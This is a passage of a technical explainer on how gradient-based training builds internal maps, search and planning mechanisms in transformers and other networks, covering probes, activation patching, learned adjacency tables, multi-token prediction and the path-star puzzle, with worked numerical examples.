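# How gradient-based learning builds internal structures for search and planning

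## What do search, planning and learning mean in a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers by running the network on examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the right answers, and adjusting every number slightly to reduce the error. Nothing in this procedure specifies a map, a route or a goal. Yet researchers have looked inside some trained networks and found records of which places or positions lead to which, along with computations that use those records to get from a start to a goal. In other cases, similar training has produced a rule of thumb that works on most examples and fails on the rest.

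No programmer writes the mechanisms a neural network may use for search or planning. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of efforts to work out what trained networks compute, describes this as normal. It says that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. We need to define some terms before we can ask whether one of those mechanisms is a search or a plan.

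### Parameters, activations and gradient descent

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, or weights. They change during training and stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input, so they change from one input to the next. The network computes them in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's activations and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Without that function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. Running an input through all the layers once is called a forward pass.

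Gradient descent is easiest to see in a network with one parameter, $w$, which multiplies its input by $w$. With $w = 2$ and an input of 3, the output is 6. If the right answer is 9, the squared error is also 9. The slope of that error with respect to $w$ is $2 \times (6 - 9) \times 3 = -18$, so raising $w$ lowers the error. Gradient descent takes a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.01, $w$ becomes 2.18, the output becomes 6.54 and the squared error drops to about 6.05. A real network does this for all its parameters at once:

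$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the error over a batch of examples, $\eta$ for the step size and $\nabla L$ for the list of slopes, one per parameter. Each step depends only on the slopes at the current parameter values. The formula has no term that favours a change towards a general method over a change towards a trick if both reduce the error equally.

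Some networks learn from reward instead of correct answers. For example, an agent playing a game receives points for good outcomes, and training shifts its parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The training steps are the same kind as those used to learn from correct answers.

Many of the networks in this field are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer divides its input into positions, which in a language model are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate list of activations for each. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer in which each of the 64 squares is a position. Information moves between positions through attention. For every position, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. It multiplies the query of position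 $i$ with the key of position $j$ to get a score, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and adds the values to position $i$ in those proportions. A unit that does this is called an attention head, and a layer usually has many. The parameters determine how the network computes queries and keys, but the proportions are activations, so a head can link different positions on different inputs.

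The number of layers in a transformer limits how many consecutive steps it can carry out in one pass. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022), an essay on what search inside a network might look like, points out that information only flows upward from layer to layer during a pass. Each layer runs only once, so if a procedure needs the same subroutine five times in a row, training has to build it five times in different places. A recurrent network can reuse one copy because it feeds its activations back through the same weights.

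### Two processes under one name

People use the word "search" for both training and the computation inside a trained network, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a network trains on ten thousand road maps. Each batch of maps changes the parameters slightly, and over time training moves through the space of possible networks towards ones with lower error. Once training stops, the parameters stay fixed. If the network then finds a route on a new map, it does so entirely through its activations, within one pass or a few.

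NicholasKees and janus describe the typical search process as one that generates candidate solutions, evaluates them, and uses the evaluations to narrow down what remains. Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many continuations of a game and follows up the promising ones, clearly fits. They list gradient descent among the processes that not everyone accepts as search. They use the term "learned search" for a search procedure that gradient descent has built inside the network, and "search" on its own will mean learned search here.

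Research on reward-trained agents has a similar pair of terms. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for decision-time planning, which helps to select the next action. They distinguish it from background planning, in which an agent uses a model of its environment during training to improve its later behaviour.

### Four searches on five places

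Take five places and four one-way roads:

A → B → C → D

A → E

B is adjacent to A because a road leads directly from A to B. D is reachable from A but not adjacent to it. Nothing is reachable from D or E. A traveller stands at A and wants to get to D.

*Discrete Planning* (LaValle, 2006), a textbook chapter on planning algorithms, defines such a problem by its states (here the places), the actions available in each state (the roads out), a rule for where each action leads, a starting state and a set of goals. The algorithm doesn't need the whole graph at the start. For example, the rules of a Rubik's cube fit on a page, and a search generates the enormous graph of cube positions step by step as it applies them.

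A forward search keeps a list of places it has found but not yet examined. It takes one off the list and checks whether it is the goal. If it isn't, the search adds any new places that roads from there lead to, and records where it came from to reach each one so it can trace the route back at the end. It also marks the places it has already found, because on a graph with loops it might otherwise circle forever. According to LaValle, the only significant difference between forward search methods is the order in which they take places off the list.

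Breadth-first search examines places in the order it listed them. It examines A and lists B and E, examines B and lists C, examines E and finds a dead end, then examines C and lists D, the destination. Because it tries every one-step route before any two-step route, and so on, the first route it finds has the fewest steps possible.

Depth-first search next examines the place it listed most recently. If that is B, it goes through B and C to D and never examines E. If it is E, it reaches the dead end and goes back to B. Which of these happens depends on the order in which the exits are listed. On a graph with several routes to the goal, the first route it finds may not be short.

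Backward search starts at D and looks for the places that lead into it. Only C leads into D, only B into C, and only A into B. No place on this graph has more than one road coming in, so backward search has only one road to follow at each step, while forward search has to choose between roads at A. LaValle recommends working backward in cases like this, where many branches lead out of the start.

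Bidirectional search runs one search from the start, A, and another from the goal, D. The search from A lists B and E, and the search from D lists C. When the search from A examines B, it finds the road to C, which the other search has already listed. This saves no work with only five places. But if every place has ten roads out and ten in, and the goal is six steps away, a search from one end may have to go through about a million routes, while two searches that meet in the middle go through about a thousand each.

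All four methods return the same route, A to B to C to D, so someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which method produced it or whether any search took place.

### What counts as planning

LaValle uses "planning" broadly, for any procedure that finds a sequence of actions leading to a goal, and makes no distinction between planning and problem solving. That works for algorithms that somebody wrote, where anyone can read the code. Bush and colleagues needed a definition for an agent trained only on reward in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with no search procedure and no model of the game built in. They define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions, and they require three things of a system that plans:

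1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

The definition doesn't specify how the system predicts consequences. Reinforcement learning, the field that studies training by reward, has usually applied "planning" only to systems that consult an explicit model of their environment. Under that usage, a network whose designers never supplied such a model would not count as planning. Bush and colleagues don't require an explicit model but still require prediction and evaluation, which they also find in definitions from neuroscience and classical AI.

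Suppose three systems at A each have D as their goal and output "go to B". The first is a table with the entry "at A, for D, take B". The second represents the line B, C, D and outputs its first step. The third represents the route through B and the route through E, computes that E is a dead end, and outputs B for that reason. Only the third clearly meets all three conditions. The second performs look-ahead, since it represents future steps and uses them to choose the present one, but it may never have evaluated the line or compared it with anything. Jenner and colleagues make this distinction about their own chess results. They tested for look-ahead along one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines, "what one might call *search*".

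The three systems behave differently when the roads change. Suppose the road from C to D closes and one from E to D opens. The table still gives B. The single-line system reaches a dead end at C and can output E only if it can produce a second line. The planner switches to E.

A bigger table would also pass such a test, so passing it doesn't prove that a network searches. Five places allow 20 possible one-way roads, which gives $2^{20}$, or about a million, road layouts, and each layout has 20 pairs of start and goal. A table with about 21 million entries would therefore answer every question correctly. Behaviour on unfamiliar layouts can make a table that size implausible, especially when the network has few parameters, but it cannot rule out every method between a table and a search. The rule "from a fork, take the exit that has another road beyond it" picks B on the original map without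 forming any route to D, and fails when the goal is E. Chess has many simple rules that work better than this one. For example, a network might favour a knight move that attacks two pieces at once only because of where the pieces stand, without representing what follows.

There is no general reason to expect training to produce search rather than stored answers, or the reverse. NicholasKees and janus compare a book of chess openings with a program that computes the same moves by searching through their consequences. The program is much shorter, which would suit a network with limited storage. But it also takes more computation to run, and a network has a fixed amount of computation per pass. Determining which of the two a network contains requires examining its internals.

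### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers most commonly examine a network's internals with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations while the network's own parameters stay frozen. Suppose a network receives a road layout, a start and a goal, and outputs the next place to go. To test if its activations encode whether place D is reachable from place A, a researcher records the activations on thousands of layouts, labels each layout "reachable" or "not reachable", and trains the probe to predict the label. The probe is usually linear, which means it computes a score $w_k \cdot g$ for each label $k$ and picks the label with the highest score. Here $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of learned weights.

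The probe is deliberately simple because the network's input already contains every road. A powerful probe could work out reachability from the roads itself, so its success would reflect its own computation rather than the network's. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), a paper on how to define internal world models, restricts probes to simple functions for this reason. Even simple probes need something to compare against, and Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews the usual checks. Researchers train the same probe on a network with random parameters, which often carries a surprising amount of readable information, or they shuffle the labels. If the probe still scores well on shuffled labels, it has memorised its examples. Bush and colleagues compared their probes with ones that received the raw puzzle board.

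A probe that passes these checks shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. An appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and computes the activations $i + j$, $i + j + k$ and $k$. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is the second activation. For inputs 2, 3 and 4, the activations are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read $i + j$ perfectly from the first activation, but changing that activation from 5 to 100 leaves the output at 9 because its output weight is 0. Large networks may also contain information that later computation never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, mentions information left over from earlier processing as an example.

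Replacing the 5 with 100 is an intervention, in which a researcher changes something inside the network and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Jenner and colleagues use a version called activation patching, which starts by running the network on two inputs that differ in one important detail. On the road graph, these might be the original layout and one where the road to D starts from E instead of C. The researcher then reruns the original layout with one component's activations copied from the altered run. If the output flips from B to E, the choice depended on information in that component. Bush and colleagues instead add a probe's weights to the activations, $g' = g + w_k$, which pushes the network towards representing label $k$, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Other researchers set a component to zero to see what the network can no longer do.

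Interventions can also mislead, because a failed one does not prove that the targeted information plays no part in the network's computation. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports probes that read information from Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models trained on both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, intervening along a single direction in the activations had the expected effect. In BAGEL, neither a single direction nor a larger set of directions had a selective effect, apparently because the information was entangled with the model's general abilities. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the network may hold the information in a form that a simple classifier cannot read. NicholasKees and janus add that a network could search over threats or constraints without ever representing a complete candidate route, in which case a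 probe trained to find routes would find nothing.

Evaluation is the hardest of the three conditions for planning to test with probes and interventions. A probe can recover a future action from the activations, and an intervention can show that changing the represented action changes behaviour. For evaluation, Bush and colleagues relied mainly on qualitative examples in which the decoded plan initially followed an unworkable route, then changed to a longer one within the first steps of the puzzle.

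## How does adjusting weights record which things are connected?

If a network can use a road map that isn't in its input, the map must be stored in its parameters. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) derived how gradient descent stores such a map. They trained transformers to write routes through a graph and analysed a version simple enough that every weight can be interpreted.

Each training example lists the source, the target, and then every place on the route in order. The route from A to C through B becomes A, C, A, B, C. The network learns to predict each place from the ones before it. At test time it receives only a source and a target and writes the route one place at a time. The input never lists the roads, so the network can learn them only from the routes.

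### Two tables and a sum

A program could do this task with two tables. The adjacency matrix has a 1 for places $i$ and $k$ if a road leads from $i$ to $k$. The reachability matrix has a 1 for target $j$ and place $k$ if some route leads from $k$ to $j$. A traveller at $i$ heading for $j$ moves to any place $k$ with a 1 in both tables, then repeats. Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can imitate this program with arbitrarily small error, provided that each position has about as many activations as there are places. A transformer therefore has room for both tables, but it is still an open question whether training fills them in.

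This program barely counts as planning under the definition Bush and colleagues use, because it never represents a place beyond the next one. It doesn't need to, since the reachability matrix already contains everything a search would have to compute.

For the analysis, Wang and colleagues fix the attention head on the target, remove the normalisation steps and reduce the rest of the layer to a single matrix. What's left are two tables of weights. $W^M$ has an entry for every pair of current place and next place, and $W^V$ has one for every pair of target and next place. At place $i$ with target $j$, the score of a candidate $k$ is $W^M_{i,k} + W^V_{j,k}$, and the network turns the scores into probabilities:

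$$\hat{p}_{i,j}(k) = \frac{\exp(W^M_{i,k} + W^V_{j,k})}{\sum_{\ell} \exp(W^M_{i,\ell} + W^V_{j,\ell})}$$

The error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct next place, added up over all predictions. Let $N_{i,j,k}$ be the number of times in the training data that the route is at $i$, heads for $j$ and goes to $k$ next, and let $N_{i,j}$ be the same count for all next places together. Then the loss is

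$$\ell = -\sum_{i,j,k} N_{i,j,k}\,(W^M_{i,k} + W^V_{j,k}) + \sum_{i,j} N_{i,j} \log \sum_{\ell} \exp(W^M_{i,\ell} + W^V_{j,\ell})$$

and its slope with respect to one entry of $W^M$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W^M_{i,k}} = -\sum_j N_{i,j,k} + \sum_j N_{i,j}\,\hat{p}_{i,j}(k)$$

The first term counts how often $k$ followed $i$, and the second is how often the network predicted it would. If the network predicts $k$ too rarely, the slope is negative, so gradient descent raises the weight.

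Three cases follow. If $i$ never occurs as a current place, both terms are zero and its row of the table never changes. If $i$ occurs but $k$ never follows it, the first term is zero and the second is positive, so the weight keeps falling for as long as training runs. If $k$ does follow $i$ somewhere, the weight cannot fall without limit, because the second term shrinks towards zero as the weight drops and the slope eventually turns negative. Real roads therefore tend to end up with higher weights than pairs without a road, and $W^M$ comes to resemble the adjacency matrix. (The theorem only gives the signs of the slopes. It doesn't say where the weights end up.)

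The same argument works for $W^V$, with the sums running over current places instead of targets. An entry for target $j$ and place $k$ does not fall forever if $k$ came next at least once on a route to $j$.

### The first update on five places

The road map from the previous section has roads from A to B, B to C, C to D and A to E. The training data contain three routes: A-B-C, C-D and A-E. All weights start at zero, so the model assigns every place a probability of 0.2 at every step.

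A is the current place in two routes. B follows A once, and the network's probability of 0.2 gives an expected count of $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, so the slope for (A, B) is $0.4 - 1 = -0.6$ and that weight rises. The slope for (A, E) is also $-0.6$. D never follows A, so the slope for (A, D) is $+0.4$ and that weight falls. With a step size of 1, each weight moves by the size of its slope. This one update reduces the total loss over the four predictions from 6.44 to about 2.28.

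Only one prediction, the step from C to D, has D as its target. In $W^V$, it raises the entry for target D and next place D by 0.8 and lowers the other four entries in that row by 0.2 each.

Now ask for a route from A to D. The network adds row A of $W^M$ to row D of $W^V$:

| Next place | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for current place A | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
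| Weight for target D | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Score | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

B, the correct choice, ties with the dead end E and with D, which no road connects to A. Nothing in the network favours B, even though the training routes contain every road the traveller needs.

More training does not reliably help. Only the route C-D changes row D of $W^V$, and it changes the entries for B and E identically, so those two entries always stay equal. The tie between B and E can break only through row A of $W^M$, which depends on the routes to C and E. On the second update the weight for (A, B) rises by 0.29 and the one for (A, E) by 0.25, which puts B slightly ahead for reasons unrelated to D. If the route A-E appeared twice in the training data, the first slopes would be $-1.4$ for (A, E) and $-0.4$ for (A, B), and the network would lean towards E, the dead end.

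### What counts as observed

Wang and colleagues call place $k$ observed for target $j$ if some training route to $j$ contains $k$ anywhere except as its source. In the example, the only place observed for D is D itself. The data contain the route C-D, but C doesn't count because it is the source of that route and the network never has to predict it there. The network can still get from C to D, since D is a neighbour of C and is observed for itself.

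The network can attach one known road to a stretch of route it has seen. Suppose there is a sixth place, F, with a road to B, and the training data include F-B-C-D. B now comes next on a route to D, so its weight for target D goes up, and the network ranks B above E as the next step from A. It therefore finds a route from A to D even though no training route goes from A to D. It starts to fail when no neighbour of the starting place has come next on a training route to the target.

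To measure this, Wang and colleagues sort test questions by degree. A question has degree 0 if the source is observed for the target, and degree 1 if the source isn't but one of its neighbours is. Of the remaining questions, those that become degree 1 when the source is replaced by one of its neighbours have degree 2, and the rest have degree 3 or more. With the original three routes, C to D is degree 1, B to D is degree 2 and A to D is degree 3.

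### The tables in trained transformers

In a first test on the simplified network, Wang and colleagues used a graph with 10 nodes and three sets of training routes: all single roads, all single roads plus 20% of the longer routes, and all routes. $W^M$ matched the adjacency matrix in all three cases. $W^V$ differed each time and matched the reachability shown in each training set, with no sign of any reachability the network would have had to deduce.

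They then trained ordinary transformers, with 1 to 6 layers and 1 to 6 heads, on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. Each position had 120 activations. Accuracy dropped as the graphs grew, and extra heads or layers made little difference. The number of activations per position mattered more, which fits the theory because 120 numbers are enough to keep 100 nodes apart but not 500.

These networks learned their attention rather than having it fixed, and in the one-layer models that performed well it settled almost entirely on the target. The two tables are harder to read in an ordinary transformer, because the layer mixes information about the current place and the target in a nonlinear step. Wang and colleagues approximated that step as a sum of two separate parts. The average cosine similarity between the approximate and real outputs was between 0.87 and 0.93, where 1 means the same direction. In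 the 100-node network, the large entries in the recovered current-place table matched the real roads exactly. With more nodes the match was less exact, but almost all roads still had large entries.

The target table shows the limit most clearly. Places that appeared on training routes to a target had high weights on average. Places from which the target was reachable, but which never appeared on a training route to it, had almost the same average weight as places with no route to it.

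Wang and colleagues also tried Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about restacking blocks. Four blocks can be arranged in 73 ways, and each arrangement becomes a node. Networks with 30, 60 or 120 activations per position all reached nearly 100% accuracy on pairs of arrangements they hadn't trained on. This shows that the method carries over to a problem that doesn't look like a map, but it doesn't test the limit, because none of the test questions had degree 2 or more.

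*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) proves that gradient descent can also store a graph in a different part of a transformer, the weights that control attention. The graph links positions in a sequence, where each item may depend on one earlier item. During the first stage of training, the attention weights converge to the graph's adjacency matrix.

### Why separately learned routes don't join

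The accuracies by degree come from *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that repeats the experiment. It used random graphs with 100 nodes and no loops. The training data contained each road on its own, plus routes for 10% of the connected pairs, and the test covered the other 90%. A one-layer transformer trained to predict the next place answered 92.6% of degree-0 questions correctly, 86.6% of degree-1 questions, 63.8% of degree-2 questions and 30.8% of degree-3 questions.

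In a graph where several roads out of a place eventually lead to the target, a network that picks any neighbour will often be right, so the 63.8% doesn't show partial success at joining routes. Adding capacity doesn't remove the gap, and Wang and colleagues still found it with six layers and six heads.

Their explanation is that the loss discourages the network from inferring new reachability. The loss is lowest when the network matches the training data exactly, so that the probability of going to $k$ from $i$ on the way to $j$ equals $N_{i,j,k}/N_{i,j}$. A network that inferred new reachability would deviate from these proportions and have a higher loss, so training would remove that knowledge.

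This claim is too strong for the five-place graph. If the weight for target D and next place B goes up by any amount, and the weight for current place C and next place B goes down by the same amount, every prediction on the training data stays the same, because C is the only current place that appears with target D in the data. The loss is therefore the same whether or not the network sends the traveller from A to B. Gradient descent doesn't find the better network because the loss doesn't slope towards it. In larger graphs, where each target occurs with many current places, the weights can't always compensate for each other like this, and the original argument is more convincing.

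How well a network infers connections it wasn't shown also depends on the shape of the graph. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) trained transformers on pairs of nodes, each labelled by whether the two are connected, and tested whether they could infer the remaining connections. The transformers succeeded on grids but struggled with graphs made of small separate chains. Grids have a regularity that a network can exploit, and *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that some networks learn maps that encode distance as well as links.

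### Training on more than the next step

If the gradient of the next-step loss doesn't move the weights towards joining routes, the gradient of a different loss might. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to predict two or three places at once, a method called multi-token prediction that several leading language models use. At test time the network still outputs one place at a time, so the only difference is in what it learned.

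Their network computes scores for the next place as before. It then multiplies them by a third table, the transfer matrix $W^T$, to get scores for the place after that. If training shows place $k'$ two steps ahead and the network expected it too rarely, the update raises the entries of $W^T$ that lead to $k'$ from any place with a positive score for the next step. In this way $W^T$ also comes to resemble the adjacency matrix. The useful part is what the two-step error does to the target table:

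$$\frac{\partial \ell^{(2)}}{\partial W^V_{j,k}} = \sum_{i,k'} \left(\hat{P}_{i,j}(k') - P_{i,j}(k')\right) N_{i,j}\, W^T_{k,k'}$$

Here $P_{i,j}(k')$ is the proportion of times $k'$ came two steps later, and $\hat{P}_{i,j}(k')$ is the proportion the network predicted. When the network underestimates $k'$, the weight of $k$ for target $j$ rises if $W^T$ has a connection from $k$ to $k'$. The formula does not require $k$ to have been on that route.

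For example, suppose we add two places, F and G, to the road map, with roads from F to G and from G to C, and train on the routes F-G-C-D and A-B-C. At F, on the way to D, the place two steps ahead is C. Once $W^T$ holds the road from B to C, training raises the weight of B for target D whenever the model underestimates C, even though no route in the data goes through B to D. This gives a traveller at A who wants to reach D a reason to choose B over E.

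As a side effect, the same error also raises the weight for going from F to B, even though no such road exists. Zhong and colleagues predicted these false roads and found them in trained networks, but their weights were small. In one 100-node network, real roads had an average weight of 2.57, and the predicted false roads averaged 0.13. In the target table, reachable but unobserved places averaged 0.31, and places with no route to the target averaged −1.21. Wang and colleagues had found hardly any difference between those two groups under next-step training.

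The gains in accuracy are real but smaller than one might hope. Zhong and colleagues got the best results after two changes. They added the true next place to the input of the transfer layer, so that a wrong guess about the first step doesn't spoil the training signal for the second, and they replaced the matrix $W^T$ with a small transformer. The table gives the percentage of correct routes on 100-node graphs:

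| What the network predicts in training | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next place only | 92.6 | 86.6 | 63.8 | 30.8 |
| Two places, separate output for each | 92.0 | 85.5 | 66.4 | 36.1 |
| Three places, separate output for each | 90.8 | 83.4 | 62.2 | 34.6 |
| Two places, true next place added | 94.1 | 90.0 | 69.5 | 39.3 |
| Two places, true next place added, six-layer transfer transformer | 94.6 | 90.1 | 72.6 | 43.8 |

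Even the best network in the table fails on more than half of the degree-3 questions. Predicting further ahead also requires enough activations per position. On 300-node graphs, plain two-place prediction with 120 activations per position scored 50.1% on degree-2 questions, worse than the 56.2% for next-place prediction. With 320 activations, it scored slightly higher than next-place prediction, at 57.5% against 55.9%.

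*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this analysis largely qualitative and objects that it never formally compares the two kinds of training. In the paper's own experiments, each input contains a new graph, so a stored map is useless. In the simplest version, two separate paths of five nodes lead out of the start, and one ends at the target. Networks trained to predict the next node chose the right path 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Networks trained to predict two nodes at once reached 100% with half a million examples.

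Predicting several nodes works better than predicting only the next one partly because next-node training allows a shortcut. During training, the network sees the correct route so far, and after the first step every node has only one road out. The network can get every later prediction right by following that road, without learning how to choose the first step. But Huang and colleagues also tested graphs that branch at every step, where this shortcut doesn't work, and predicting several nodes still did better in most settings. They prove that a two-layer transformer trained this way on a very small graph learns to work backwards from the target. The first layer attends to the target, and the second finds the node with a road into it. The extra prediction uses the first layer's output directly, which gives that layer its own training signal, whereas next-node training mixes the signals for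 the two layers.

Networks with other architectures also fail to join facts. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds of 1,024 states, where actions lead from one state to another and follow a rule. For example, "left" may always undo "right", or one action may equal another done twice, as a grandparent is a parent's parent. They withheld 5% of the transitions, all of which could be deduced from the rule and the remaining transitions. Transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models (a newer kind of sequence model) that saw every intermediate state of two-step paths learned the training transitions perfectly but did no better than chance on the withheld ones. Wang and colleagues had described the failure to join routes as a limitation of current transformers, but these results suggest that the training objective causes much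 of it.

When Detkov and Thomson hid the intermediate states from the input, so that the networks had to combine the two actions internally, average accuracy on three types of rule rose to 96%. Under both kinds of training, every network failed on another rule, that repeating an action several times leads back to the start. In the grandparent case, some training paths went through two parent steps to a person who was the answer to a withheld grandparent question. Without those paths, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%. Accuracy also fell when one withheld fact depended on another. A transformer trained on two-step paths got 95% of the facts that followed directly from its training data, but only 49% of those that required an extra round of inference. Training on four-step paths raised that 49% to 95%.

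### What random walkers leave in the activations

All these experiments use data that include names for the places. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses data without them. A walker starts at the centre of a grid and must arrive at a fixed endpoint after exactly 20 steps. The network receives only the walker's moves so far, as a list of lefts, rights, ups and downs, and predicts the next one.

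Knowing the walker's position helps predict its next move when the walk has a set endpoint. Suppose the walker must return to the centre and after five moves is two squares to the right of it and one above. If every valid walk is equally likely, the next move is left with probability 32%, down with 28%, up with about 21% and right with about 19%. Without an endpoint, a walker on an open grid would go each way 25% of the time from every square, so a network could predict its moves as well as possible without a map.

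The paper studies transformers with one or two layers, trained on three kinds of walk: one that returns to the centre, one with two possible endpoints and one with obstacles. All the transformers reached the lowest possible loss. The first attention layer averages all the moves so far, weighting them about equally. Left and right push the activations in opposite directions, as do up and down, so the average gives the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps. Another component encodes the time. A linear fit using only horizontal displacement, vertical displacement and time explained 86% to 99% of the variance in the activations after that layer.

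This map was nearly the same for all three kinds of walk. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling, the well-trained networks scored 0.95 to 0.97 against each other right after attention. The later computation turned position and time into the probabilities for the particular walk, and similarity dropped sharply. For example, the similarity between a one-layer network trained with obstacles and one trained on returning walks fell from 0.82 to 0.43.

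The networks also distinguish squares when predicting the next move doesn't require it. Because of the obstacles, three squares have exactly the same probabilities for the next move but different probabilities for later moves, and the activations after attention still separate them. The tables in *ALPINE*, by contrast, hold only what helped with the next prediction somewhere in the data. The networks probably separate these squares because averaging the moves gives their position with very little computation.

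Recurrent networks reached the same loss on the same walks. Probes could read the position from their activations too, but it was mixed with other information and never appeared as a separate stage. So the statistics of the walks determine what a network must track, while the architecture affects how the network represents it. The paper did not test any of its networks on walks unlike those in training. On a far larger scale, *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) recovers a street map of Manhattan from a language model trained on random walks through the city.

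## Why do learned maps contain distances that no example showed?

The grid walkers' networks could get a position by averaging moves. A list of links between named places contains nothing to average, since each example shows only that one place is next to another. Yet networks that memorise such a list can come to encode the distances between places, including places that never appeared together in an example. The clearest evidence comes from a puzzle originally designed to make networks fail.

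### A path with one hard step

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built the puzzle on a graph they call a path-star, in which several arms of equal length leave a centre and never branch or meet. The network receives the links in random order, the centre, and the last place on one arm, called a leaf. It must write the path from the centre to that leaf. Every example uses new random labels, so memorising old graphs doesn't help.

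Suppose the arms are S → 7 → 2 → 9 and S → 4 → 8 → 5, and the leaf is 5. The answer is S, 4, 8, 5. S has two exits, and only the far end of each arm shows which is right. After that, 4 and 8 have one exit each, so each step takes a single lookup in the list. The puzzle is easy in reverse, because only 8 leads to 5, only 4 leads to 8, and only S leads to 4.

Next-token training allows the shortcut from the previous section, because the input already contains the correct 4 when the network predicts 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the network has learned the cheat, the later steps produce almost no error and so almost no gradient. The network then has to learn the entire backward procedure from the error on the first step alone.

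Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is extremely hard. If the procedure is $\ell$ lookups in a row, each chosen from $c$ candidate operations, there are $c^\ell$ combinations, or 100,000 for five lookups with ten candidates each. One wrong lookup leads to an arbitrary place, so all the wrong combinations predict the first step about equally badly, and the error has no slope towards the right combination.

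They trained transformers and Mamba, a state-space model, on 200,000 examples until the networks got every training example right. On new graphs of the same shape, the networks chose the correct arm about once in $d$ attempts, where $d$ is the number of arms. That is what guessing would achieve. When the researchers inserted a random first step, the networks almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the leaf. (The exceptions were graphs with many arms, which were hard to train on at all.)

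Two changes to the training show that the networks could have represented a solution. The first had networks write the path from the leaf back to the centre, and they learned the task. The second replaced the correct path in the input with dummy symbols, so the networks had to predict all the places from the graph alone. Most networks then failed to fit even the training data, but on some easier graphs the networks succeeded on new examples too, and they learned the last places first.

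Huang and colleagues' multi-token results showed that other training objectives can also help. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained networks to predict the order in which later tokens appear. On graphs with five arms of length five, this was the only tested method to reach perfect accuracy, and multi-token prediction failed. Results also depend on the number of distinct training examples. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) kept the original limit of 200,000 examples and reported lower scores for two existing methods than papers that generate new graphs for every batch.

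### The same puzzle from memory

Nagarajan returned to the puzzle with Noroozizadeh and two other colleagues in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They used the same path-star for every example and left the list of links out of the prompt. In some training examples, the network is given a place and must name a neighbour. These examples cover every link in both directions. In others, it is given a leaf and must produce the path from the centre. The path examples cover 75% of the arms, and the test uses the remaining arms, where the network has seen every link but never a path.

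The main graphs had 5,000 or 10,000 arms, with paths of 5 to 10 places. Guessing among 10,000 arms would be right 0.01% of the time. A 12-layer transformer and a Mamba model of similar size reached up to 100% accuracy on unseen arms, and stayed far above chance when they scored lower.

The network learned the places along the path in no particular order. If the later steps had taught it to work backwards, it should have learned the last places first, as the networks with dummy symbols did. Noroozizadeh and colleagues then removed the later steps from the loss and trained only on the links and the first step of each path. The networks still predicted the first step on unseen arms, again with up to 100% accuracy, although this should have been nearly impossible by the earlier argument about combinations.

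On these large graphs, however, a transformer trained on the links in only one direction failed to find paths from the centre. Adding blank positions to the prompt gave the network more computation before its answer and sped up learning. On graphs where the arms branch at every step, accuracy was above chance, but the task was much harder when the training and test paths came from separate arms.

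### A table or an atlas

The network succeeds because of how it stores the places. A language model has an embedding for every token, a list of numbers that it substitutes for the token's name. Embeddings are parameters, so training adjusts them. Most theories of how networks store facts nevertheless treat them as arbitrary labels and put the facts in a separate matrix. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) describes this arrangement, a linear associative memory, as a trainable matrix between fixed input and output embeddings. With $\Phi(u)$ for the embedding of place $u$, the score for $v$ as a neighbour of $u$ is

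$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)^\top W\, \Phi(v)$$

The matrix $W$ holds the adjacency table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues contrast this with what they call geometric memory, which in its simplest form needs no separate table:

$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u) \cdot \Phi(v)$$

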